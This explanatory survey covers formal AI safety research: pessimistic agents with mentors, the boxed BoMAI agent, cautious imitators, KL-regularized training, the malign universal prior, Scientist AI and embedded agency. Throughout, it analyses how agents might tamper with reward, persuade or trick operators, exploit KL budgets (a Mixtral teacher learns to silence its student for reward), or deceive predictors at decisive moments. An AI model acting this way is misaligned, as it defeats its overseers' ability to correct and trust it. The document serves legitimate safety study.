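Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that ranks its hypotheses by their current weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a fixed number β. It then judges each policy by the kept hypothesis under which that policy does worst:

chosen policy = argmax over policies π of min over kept hypotheses ν of V(ν, π)

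V(ν, π) is the expected discounted reward of π if ν is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent has three hypotheses and has to choose between an unfamiliar plan and a familiar one.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of unfamiliar plan | Value of familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.6 |

The unfamiliar plan has an expected value of 0.75, so AIXI would choose it. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent keeps hypotheses 1 and 2. The unfamiliar plan is then worth 0.2 in the worst case, so the agent chooses the familiar one. With β = 0.6, it would keep only hypothesis 1 and choose the unfamiliar plan. A low β can make the agent more reckless than AIXI, because the agent then ignores the less probable hypotheses.

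Since a pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, a person who can choose an action in the agent's place. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's policy, with probabilities equal to their weights. It calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were true, and lets the mentor act if that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also lets the mentor act whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

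In the example, the agent's own worst-case value is 0.6. If the mentor would certainly choose the familiar plan too, the agent gains nothing by handing control to the mentor, so it acts alone. Suppose instead that the mentor has a 1/2 chance of choosing the unfamiliar plan, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent then hands over control only if it draws a mentor policy that chooses the unfamiliar plan, together with hypothesis 1, and the margin is below 0.4. The chance of this is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 7%. If the mentor tries the unfamiliar plan, the agent learns from the result.

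Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the chance that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero.

### Why a pessimist respects precedent

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. One hypothesis, μ_E, matches the true environment μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Before E happens, no evidence can lower the weight of μ_E relative to μ, as with the threats in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. If the agent keeps μ_E, any policy whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another policy, or hands over to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

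The pessimistic agent responds to every threat of this kind that has enough weight. With w(μ_E) for the prior weight of μ_E, the theorem comes to

probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, as long as they set β close enough to 1. But the theorem requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses, and the agent's actual rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The agent's class of programs must also include one that recognizes, from the history and the next action, whether E is about to happen.

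These conditions can require β to be extremely close to 1. If μ_E takes 100 bits to describe, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first for a while, so that the evidence raises the weight of the true environment. If that weight reaches 1/2 and describing E takes another 20 bits, 1 − β only has to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁹. But describing an event like "this action will eventually lead to a disaster" could take far more than 20 bits, because the program has to compute which actions lead to disaster.

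A higher β also makes the agent avoid harmless novelties. For example, one hypothesis is that all reward stops at step 1,000,000. If the agent keeps this hypothesis until that step, it values every policy at 0 and has to call the mentor, although nothing is wrong. Unless the mentor tries them first, the agent has the same reason to avoid a new medicine as a new poison.

The theorem also restricts only the action that completes an event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, and heads earns a reward of 1 and tails 1/2. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, so an observer would become 99% sure that the coin was biased. The mentor alone would probably never have caused that event. This is consistent with the theorem because the agent can bring the record close to the 99% threshold and leave the last toss to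 the mentor. Choosing heads more often is an improvement here, but an agent could lead up to a harmful event in the same way, and a mentor who didn't see the danger could complete it.

Pessimism may also discourage reward tampering. In the magic box example, AIXI holds up the sheet of paper to test whether its reward comes from the camera or from the box, because it risks only 0.1 for a chance to gain 200. A pessimist that keeps both hypotheses considers only the possible loss and continues working. But a pessimist with β = 0.9 discards the box hypothesis once the camera hypothesis has a weight above 0.9, and then it tampers. Cohen and Hutter give only an informal argument on this point, and advise taking the argument for danger more seriously than the reassuring one.

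No theorem guarantees that a pessimistic agent will do better than its mentor in general, and Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level. They still expect it to do better, because they think people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to remove the agent's reason to seek power. Their agent, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. The agent plans only for reward in the current episode, which has a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first records a reward of 0 for every remaining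 step of the episode, and then the door opens. The agent's rewards for the episode are therefore fixed before its messages can affect anything outside the room.

A person, the mentor, sometimes chooses the agent's actions for a whole episode. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to the information the agent expects to gain, capped at 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum.

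The agent also has to learn that the outside world can't affect its reward. It might instead adopt a version of the channel hypothesis, in which its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory cell. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changes that number.

The remedy is a prior that penalizes memory. Each hypothesis is a program that has unlimited working memory between episodes but only ℓ cells of a separate memory during an episode. The prior multiplies the hypothesis's weight by c^ℓ, where c is a number between 0 and 1. The true hypothesis can wait until the door opens to compute what happens outside. A hypothesis in which the reward depends on outside events has to compute those events before it outputs the reward, which should take more memory. If it takes 10 more cells and c is 0.1, the penalty divides the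 hypothesis's weight by an additional factor of 10 billion.

Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if, under it, an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. They prove that, as c approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign hypotheses approaches 1. The proof assumes that every non-benign hypothesis, if sufficiently accurate, needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate hypothesis does. This is plausible but hard to check. A perfectly accurate hypothesis has to track the operator in detail, and a slightly rougher one might save enough memory to model part of the outside world as well. The assumption holds only if the required accuracy is too high to allow such savings.

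Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, revise the prior so that it also penalizes a program for having more internal states, since doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a memory cell. They also look for evidence on a public leaderboard of learning programs, taking the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each of ten simulated tasks. The widest layer had 8 to 128 units in the eight tasks with up to 11 variables, and 400 and 1,600 units in the two tasks with 24. They call this evidence preliminary. It compares unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption is about one environment that contains another, and programmers don't necessarily choose the smallest network that would work.

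Reducing c makes the safety result more likely to hold, but it also reduces the weight of the true hypothesis, because that hypothesis needs some memory too. The bound on how often the mentor has to take over is inversely proportional to that weight, so a stronger safety guarantee comes with a looser bound on how much guidance the agent needs. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent takes to become unambitious.

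The agent gives people text, and it has an incentive to offer proposals that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover that a proposal was faulty and try again, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against a new proposal. But an operator who leaves the room with a convincing but mistaken plan can do a lot of damage with it. The agent has no incentive to cause or prevent that damage.

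### Imitating a person and asking when unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that has no reward to tamper with, because it only imitates a person, the demonstrator. Each of its hypotheses is a policy that the demonstrator might be following. The agent keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all the more probable ones. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

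| | Left | Right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Imitator | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the demonstrator's true policy is among the kept hypotheses, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action on its own. But it may also ask the demonstrator, who may choose the same action, so the action's total probability can be up to 1.3 times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge. These factors can multiply over many steps. After 20 such steps, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator could have a chance of about one in 5,000, since 1.3²⁰ is about 190.

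Cohen and colleagues therefore need to limit how often the imitator asks. Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, and |A| the number of actions. They prove that the true policy stays among the kept hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, and that

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

From this they derive a bound on the probability of any event within t steps under the imitator, as long as the true policy stays among the kept hypotheses. For an event with a very small probability p under the demonstrator, the bound is roughly t² · s / (log 1/p)³. This goes to zero as p does, so an event that the demonstrator would never cause is also impossible under the imitator.

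The bound is weak for events that are merely very unlikely, because it falls only with the cube of a logarithm. With two actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, it guarantees nothing unless p is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The imitator did much better in a simulation. It recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wanted a particular mix of restaurants from night to night, and would quit if the recommendations clearly came from a different mix. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses about how the demonstrator chose. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about a third of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. If the hypotheses started with equal weights, s was about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum that s bounds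 can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, so the theorem doesn't explain the good result.

The theorem's strength is its generality. It applies to an agent that learns while it acts, in an environment that never resets. Earlier formal work on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as it would for a driver who got a new car after every crash.

The rule is also relevant to inner alignment, the problem that a system can perform well throughout its training and still have learned something other than what its designers intended. A Bayesian imitator might include a hypothesis that predicts the demonstrator correctly for years and then predicts a harmful action at a crucial moment. An imitator that acted on its whole mixture might then take the action. Under the minimum rule, one hypothesis that disagrees with the others can make the imitator ask the demonstrator, but it can't raise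 an action's probability above the level in the true policy.

Whether this is a solution depends on how many questions people can answer. Many hypotheses could each make the agent ask a question at a different time. Because α has to be smaller than w, the limit on the number of questions grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. If the true policy takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is more than 10¹²⁰. Starting with a period of pure demonstration would raise w, but only if most of the wrong hypotheses make different predictions from the true one during that period. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also have no general method for choosing α, and they expect that in many real settings no hypothesis will match the demonstrator exactly.

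Even a perfect imitator would be no more capable than the person it imitates.

### Staying close to an imitator

To get better results than imitation allows, designers can train an agent to maximize reward while penalizing it for departing from an imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, report that all the leading language models of the time were trained this way, with a model that predicts text as the imitator. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another name for relative entropy:

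KL(agent ‖ imitator) = Σ over action sequences x of P(x | agent) · log [P(x | agent) / P(x | imitator)]

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. If the imitator gives some behaviour a probability of 1/1,000 and the agent always does it, the divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviours with a probability as low as about 1/22,000. If the imitator gives a behaviour a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, so no finite budget allows it.

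But a Bayesian imitator rarely rules anything out completely. Suppose a person would never open a certain door, but the imitator hasn't seen enough of the person to be sure, so it assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to the person opening it. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

Cohen and colleagues prove that new situations make this much worse. For every hypothesis about how the person acts, the imitator has another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event E, and then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward. The second hypothesis takes Δ more bits to write as a program, because it must also describe E, the reward function, a planning procedure and a target amount of reward. The relative weights of the two hypotheses don't change before E, since their predictions are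 the same. Once E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight is on hypotheses that predict the person will now pursue the reward. The agent can then pursue it for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

The total number of nats the agent needs doesn't grow with the length of its life. If Δ is 1,000 bits, it needs at most about 690 nats. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per word allows 10,000 nats over a million words.

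More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the record grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows only that a policy with nearly the maximum reward fits within a modest budget. The result is a reason for concern about safety if such policies are harmful, as the earlier arguments about reward tampering suggest they are for capable agents.

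### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral model played the student and also served as the imitator. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

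Cohen and colleagues first tried fixed penalties per token, but the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything useful. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total budget for the conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

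With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the imitator predicted more silence, so staying silent used little of the remaining budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and so increased the reward. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't silence the student reliably, but it used almost all its budget trying.

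Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and judged which teacher behaved better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat teacher and rose for the 20-nat teacher. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher stayed within 10 nats of the model but was more than 10 nats from the people the model had learned from.

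The experiment supports only part of the theory. As the theory predicts, the agent found a simple behaviour that the imitator couldn't rule out. But silence is simple regardless of the reward it earns, so the result doesn't confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. Mixtral also isn't an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues consider both the model and the training too weak to test the theorem directly.

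### Replacing the imitator with a pessimist

Their proposed repair is to measure the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help. While the true policy is among its kept hypotheses, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Dividing by a smaller probability gives a larger penalty, so

KL(agent ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ person)

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the cautious imitator therefore stays within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never open the door, neither will the agent. But the agent may always do something that the person would do only once in 22,000 times, so the designers also have to trust the person's rare behaviour.

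The drawback is that the agent may run out of permitted actions. In the example with Left and Right, the cautious imitator's probabilities added up to only 0.7. An agent that always chose for itself in such a situation would use at least ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36 nats each time, so a budget of 10 nats would cover at most 28 choices. After that, it would have to ask for help. In an extreme case, the kept hypotheses together rule out every action, and the agent can't act without help.

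Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow somewhat superhuman performance, though not the best possible. They couldn't test it, because nobody has a practical way to approximate the cautious imitator. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the kept hypotheses, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include a model close enough to the truth.

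## Can the predictor itself lead the agent astray?

The proofs that the inductor predicts well require the mixture to contain the true hypothesis, but not to give it the most weight. A false hypothesis can outweigh it for a long time by making the same predictions. In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), Paul Christiano argued that some of the heaviest hypotheses under the universal prior may describe worlds whose inhabitants are trying to manipulate whoever uses the prior. Researchers call a prior with this property malign, and they still disagree about whether the universal prior is malign. The question also matters for a system that only predicts.

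### How a short program can contain a manipulator

Christiano imagines that people give an AI a camera, apply the universal prior to the camera's data and base important decisions on the predictions. The true hypothesis must describe the laws of physics, then specify where the camera is and how it turns light into bits. This second part, which researchers call the bridge rule, may be long because the universe contains a vast number of places to put a camera and the laws of physics don't single out this one.

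A rival hypothesis could produce the same data by another route:

1. A short program simulates a universe with simple laws until intelligent life develops there. The program only has to describe the laws and the starting state, not the life.
2. The inhabitants discover that a short program could produce their universe. They infer that the universal prior gives it weight, and that some programs would read data from particular places in it.
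3. Some of them want to influence other universes, so they look for civilizations that use the universal prior to make important decisions.
4. They work out what a camera in such a civilization would record, and write this data in the places that are simplest to read.
5. At a decisive moment, they write something false.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates how a detour can make a program shorter. Suppose a version of the programming language Python requires programmers to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to type the command "exec" with each letter repeated ten times, followed by the program in quotation marks, because "exec" runs quoted text as ordinary Python. Xu estimates that a program for a universe with intelligent life might need only 10 to 1,000 bytes. The lower figures come from the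 Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule.

A program that predicts correctly and then starts to deceive doesn't have to be longer than one that only predicts correctly. As Xu points out, the inhabitants decide when to deceive, so the program doesn't need to contain that instruction.

The table compares the two hypotheses, with invented lengths in bits.

| Part of the description | True hypothesis | Rival |
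|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 300 | 300 |
| Finding the right place and reading it | 200 | 50 |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance that the inhabitants try this | – | 10 |
| Their choice of our camera among all their targets | – | 130 |
| Total | 500 | 490 |

Probabilities count as bits because halving a probability has the same effect on the weight as adding one bit to the program. The inhabitants need only 130 bits to pick out our camera because they ignore places where nobody uses the prior to decide anything. Christiano calls this advantage the anthropic update. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a universal computer that favours a given group of inhabitants, and that one decision in 1,000 is important enough to interest them. Ignoring the other universes and decisions would save them 30 to 40 bits. Nobody has calculated the real lengths, so we don't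 know which hypothesis is shorter.

### One false prediction at the right time

In this example, the rival is 10 bits shorter, so it starts with 1,024 times the weight of the true hypothesis. This ratio stays the same as long as both hypotheses give every percept the same probability, even for a billion steps.

Suppose people then ask whether a new reactor is safe to switch on. The reactor will melt down, but the inhabitants of the simulated universe write that it will run normally. If these are the only two hypotheses, the mixture gives the meltdown a probability of 1/1,025, or about 0.1%, and people switch the reactor on. After the meltdown, the weight of the simulated-universe hypothesis drops to zero and the mixture predicts very well again.

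Solomonoff's theorem does not prevent this. If the true world is deterministic and its description takes 500 bits, the product of the probabilities that the mixture assigns to the actual percepts is at least 2^(−500). The false prediction about the reactor contributes a factor of about 2^(−10), so the theorem allows up to 50 errors of this size. The bound on total squared error, about 173, also allows the false prediction, because one step adds at most 1. Neither bound limits when the errors happen or how much damage they do.

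### The version aimed at AIXI

*Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* (2021), by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, applies the argument to an agent that acts. "Acausal" means that neither universe physically affects the other. The inhabitants influence the agent only because it considers a program that simulates them.

AIXI's programs receive its actions as input, so the inhabitants of a program's universe could read those actions in one place and write the agent's percepts in another. They could predict accurately as long as the agent does what they want, and predict disaster if it doesn't.

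Small demands are much easier to enforce than large ones. Suppose ignoring their demand really gives the agent a reward of 0.8 per step, and obeying gives 0.79. The rival also predicts 0.79 for obeying, but it predicts a reward of 0 forever if the agent ignores the demand. If w is the rival's weight, the agent expects 0.8(1 − w) per step from ignoring the demand, so it obeys when w is above 1.25%. The rival could have this much weight even if its program were six bits longer than the true one. If obeying gave only 0.3, the rival would need a weight above 62.5%, and its program would have to be shorter than the true one.

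Diffractor expects a rival longer than the truth to affect only something like the hundredth decimal place of the agent's probabilities. That would be true if the rival were over 300 bits longer, but one only a few bits longer has enough weight to matter. An agent that obeys the threat also never runs the test that exposed the rival in the reactor example. As with a dogmatic prior, it never finds out what would have happened if it had disobeyed, so the threat keeps its weight.

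### Can the inhabitants know where to write?

In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Michael Cohen objected that the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't know which parts of it anyone reads. He describes each program as a machine that simulates the universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which it can't read. Since nothing on the output tape affects the universe, the inhabitants can't find out by experiment what the machine has written.

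Cohen gives an example of a machine with 80 possible combinations of internal state and symbols on its other tapes. For each combination, the machine may write 0, 1 or nothing. However intelligent the inhabitants are, they can't rule out any of the 3^80 possible sets of output instructions, which amounts to about 127 bits of uncertainty.

Cohen adds that if the inhabitants of a universe believe someone is running it for its predictions, they can infer that those predictions have been good so far. The best way for them to keep the predictions good is to change nothing. A deliberate false prediction would probably end the simulation, so most of the inhabitants would oppose it.

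In the discussion that followed, Christiano answered that almost none of the possible output instructions read a particular camera on Earth either. The inhabitants only need to control places that a larger share of the instructions read, so they don't need to know which instructions are in use. They can also write in many places at once, for example by encoding a message in the highest-energy events in their universe or in star-sized clumps of matter. In the table's example, one set of instructions in 2^200 reads our camera and one in 2^50 reads something the inhabitants control. If they don't know whether the machine will copy their 0s and 1s or swap them, they lose one more bit by guessing.

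Cohen's objection shows that the inhabitants can't be sure of controlling the predictions, but Christiano's argument only requires their share of the instructions to be larger than the camera's. Neither researcher can calculate the shares. Cohen's doubt about motive is harder to answer. If only one set of instructions in 2^50, or about 10^15, reads the inhabitants' message, they need an extremely valuable target or a way to send the message that uses extremely few resources.

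### Is the effect too small to matter?

A reader of Diffractor's summary objected that there are too few simple universes to target all the complicated ones. In the table, the rival universe, its channel and the decision to interfere take 360 bits. If the inhabitants divide the resulting weight equally among 2^130 cameras, the hypothesis for each camera has a weight of 2^(−490), more than the true hypothesis's 2^(−500). With 2^150 cameras, each would get 2^(−510), and the true hypothesis would be ahead by 10 bits. Another reader replied that the inhabitants needn't choose a target in advance, because they could work out from their input which universe they were dealing with. But they would have to predict correctly while they were still working that out.

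Civilizations with opposite aims might also cancel one another's influence. Xu thinks the simplest one may have most of the weight, because each extra bit needed to describe a civilization halves its weight. If 100 civilizations had equal weight, each could interfere with 1% probability, so they would rarely conflict.

Xu suggests that a designer could try to remove the anthropic update by choosing the universal computer according to precise historical data, which the inhabitants could predict only by simulating our history in detail. If that removed the 20 to 30 bits they gain by targeting people who use a favourable computer, the rival in the table would be 10 to 20 bits longer than the truth. But a civilization with enough computing power could still simulate the history.

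Cole Wyeth at first rejected the malign-prior argument because he thought that if the universal prior gave weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation, then so should we. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why he now takes the argument more seriously. We know that any predictor we use is part of our universe, but the universal prior includes no assumption that a computer is doing the predicting. Extra bits are therefore needed to specify that the data come from a robot's camera rather than, say, the inside of a star. The simulation hypothesis needs fewer of these bits because the simulators look only for decision makers.

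Wyeth still thinks the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. The other universe would have to be simple, develop intelligent life fairly early and have enough computing power to run a huge number of simulations. Its inhabitants would also have to care a lot about influencing other universes, and perhaps coordinate with other civilizations trying to do the same.

The rival also loses weight if its predicted interventions don't happen. Wyeth argues that moments worth interfering with must have short descriptions, and therefore become rare. Only about two million descriptions are 20 bits long or shorter, so at most about two in a million of a trillion steps can have one. If many of these moments pass without interference, the agent learns that it probably isn't in a simulation of this kind. But that may take many years, and the fear of interference could affect the agent's decisions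 until then.

No computer can run the universal prior, so it is unclear what anyone would actually be using. In the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), one reader calls the hypothetical itself confused, because the answer depends on how someone got access to an uncomputable prior or which approximation they used. David Matolcsi takes nearly the opposite view in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). He thinks the argument depends little on Solomonoff's prior, and that a more general argument can replace it.

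### Charging for computing time

The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs, so a program can simulate a whole universe without losing weight for the time it takes. A speed prior penalizes running time as well as length. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, just as adding one bit to its length would.

Suppose a fast program can predict the camera in 2^60 steps, and the rival needs 2^300 steps to simulate its universe. The rival then loses 240 bits to the fast program. But a program that simulates our own universe in full would lose about as much. The hypotheses with the most weight would be shortcuts, and we wouldn't know how they worked. Xu reports an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs may also be malign. A fast program may save time by searching for another program to do the predicting, and the program it finds might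 have goals of its own.

A reader of Wyeth's essay proposed considering only programs up to a fixed length and running time. The total error then has a bound that depends on the length of the best predictor within those limits. But as another reader replied, a program with goals can still be accurate nearly all the time and wait for the right moment to make a false prediction.

A review published with Xu's essay argues that penalizing time doesn't solve the problem for a sufficiently intelligent predictor. Such a predictor could reason about what civilizations in simple universes typically want without simulating those universes step by step, much as a biologist can reason about evolution without simulating every animal. It might then conclude that being in a simulation best explains its observations. This makes the danger more general but harder to assess, because the reviewer gives an informal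 story rather than a theorem.

### A wrong belief that looks like a wrong goal

A reader of Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026) objected that the theory of AIXI can't represent inner misalignment, because AIXI's designers simply give it a goal. Wyeth answered that the process that produces the reward is part of AIXI's environment, so AIXI has to learn how that process works. A malign hypothesis with too much prior weight could give AIXI a lasting false belief about the process. AIXI would still maximize its expected reward, but it might seem to an observer to have learned the wrong goal.

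Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 0.8 per step. It gives 5% weight to a hypothesis that all reward will end if anyone empties the red bin. Guarding the bin takes time and lowers the robot's reward to 0.78 per step. If someone is sure to empty the bin when it is unguarded, leaving it unguarded has an expected reward of only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 per step. The robot therefore guards the bin, and its owner may conclude that it has learned to value bins.

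If she manages to empty the bin and the rewards continue, the robot will abandon the hypothesis and stop guarding the bin. A robot that valued the bin itself would keep trying to protect it. The same behaviour can therefore call for different repairs. Emptying the bin would show which repair the robot needs, but its guarding prevents that test.

### Is a predictor that takes no actions safer?

Training might give a system goals even if it only answers questions and doesn't need a reward signal to protect or a plan to carry out. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), trace the danger to goals that nobody specified. A model trained to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives. If people then reward it for answers they like, training favours answers for their effects on people.

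Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a probability above 50%, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Otherwise, the bank fails 5% of the time. Forecasts of 99% and 5% would therefore both match the bank's actual chance of failing, but the expected squared error is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the first and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the second. If developers train the system to reduce this error on its published forecasts, they reward it for causing the bank to fail.

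Bengio's proposed alternative, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Bengio and colleagues, most of them at the research organization LawZero, want to make the predictor's training "consequence-invariant". Training would correct only unjustifiable inconsistencies, such as giving a statement a probability of 70% and its opposite 50%. Developers would never train the predictor on answers it has given in use, or choose its successors based on the effects of those answers. The bank's failure therefore couldn't reinforce the forecast that caused it.

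Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor disinterested because it has no preference among the outcomes its predictions could bring about. It could still predict how other agents would lie or scheme, since predicting an action is different from choosing it. Earlier work on question-answering systems was about how to contain a superintelligence after it was built. Scientist AI's developers would instead contain the system from the start of training, so that it would be highly unlikely to develop preferences.

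Bengio and colleagues offer two semi-formal arguments, one that the predictor is accurate and one that its answers are safe to use. Both assume that the predictor is honest, meaning that its answers approximate the Bayesian probabilities of the statements in their context. People could use the predictor for forecasting and science, or as a guard that checks another system's actions. Where a task requires an agent, separate code that people can inspect would supply the agency, and the predictor's answers would determine what that code may do.

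The bank example shows a difficulty that remains even when the predictor has no bad incentive. The predictor must give a number, and both 5% and 99% would be honest. Its designers could ask it what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which gives 5%. But this doesn't always work. If a forecast of a flu epidemic persuades people to get vaccinated, a forecast that assumed nobody would read it will be wrong.

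People can also turn honest answers into a powerful agent. Suppose a program generates a million plans, uses the predictor to forecast how much profit each would make, and carries out the best one. Together they form an AIXI-style agent, with the predictor as its inductor and the program as its intervener. A safety check could block every action with more than a one in a million chance of serious harm. But if the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each just below the limit, it will cause serious harm three or four times a year on average. The check would have to account for the combined risk, and someone would have to define "serious harm".

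These precautions could also make the system less useful. A predictor that can't learn from the results of its own answers may improve more slowly than an agent that tries things and sees what works. Each additional check takes time and blocks some useful actions, which gives users a reason to weaken the checks.

Consequence-invariant training also doesn't settle whether the prior is malign. The training is meant to keep the predictor from having goals, but the worry about the universal prior concerns the inhabitants of worlds the predictor considers possible. Scientist AI assigns probabilities to statements rather than running every program that could produce a camera's data, so the argument about bridge rules may not carry over. If it did, honesty wouldn't help, because in the reactor example even a perfectly honest Bayesian predictor would report a 0.1% chance of a meltdown.

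## What changes when the agent is part of the world it models?

AIXI's equation places the agent outside the world, so nothing in the environment can interfere with the computation that chooses the agent's actions. Researchers call this assumption the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body. A real agent would run on a computer that its surroundings can heat, break or reprogram. Newer versions of AIXI can predict themselves and other agents like them, but most of the safety proofs described so far assume the boundary.

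*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the boundary between agent and environment with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only on its screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, so he may be unsure which game he is playing, but he is never unsure what a given game will do next. He doesn't have to think about himself, because his brain isn't part of the game.

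### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs, and no program can compute AIXI's actions, so none of its hypotheses can fully describe a world that contains AIXI.

Limiting computing power doesn't close this gap. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. With l = 20, there are about two million such programs, so running them all can take two million times t steps per cycle. AIXItl is therefore too slow to be one of its own hypotheses, and a larger version would have the same problem.

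When the world responds to the agent's computation, for example because it contains a copy of the agent, the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Solomonoff's convergence guarantee assumes that it is, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

AIXI also has no natural way to represent damage to its own hardware. In the 2014 dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger argues that AIXI might drop an anvil on the computer it runs on. It could learn to predict what a camera pointed at its memory chips would show, but it would still expect its future actions to follow from its present memories. A person who sees others die can conclude that she could die too, because she knows she is like them, whereas AIXI doesn't count itself among the objects it observes.

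A fictional defender in the dialogue suggests punishing AIXI whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what its programmers punish, which isn't always what would destroy it. It might also notice that the punishments come from people's hands, and test what happens when the hands are gone. The defender then suggests adding programs that can output a special symbol for death. But a program that reproduces everything seen so far and then outputs a symbol it has never used is longer than one that continues the existing pattern.

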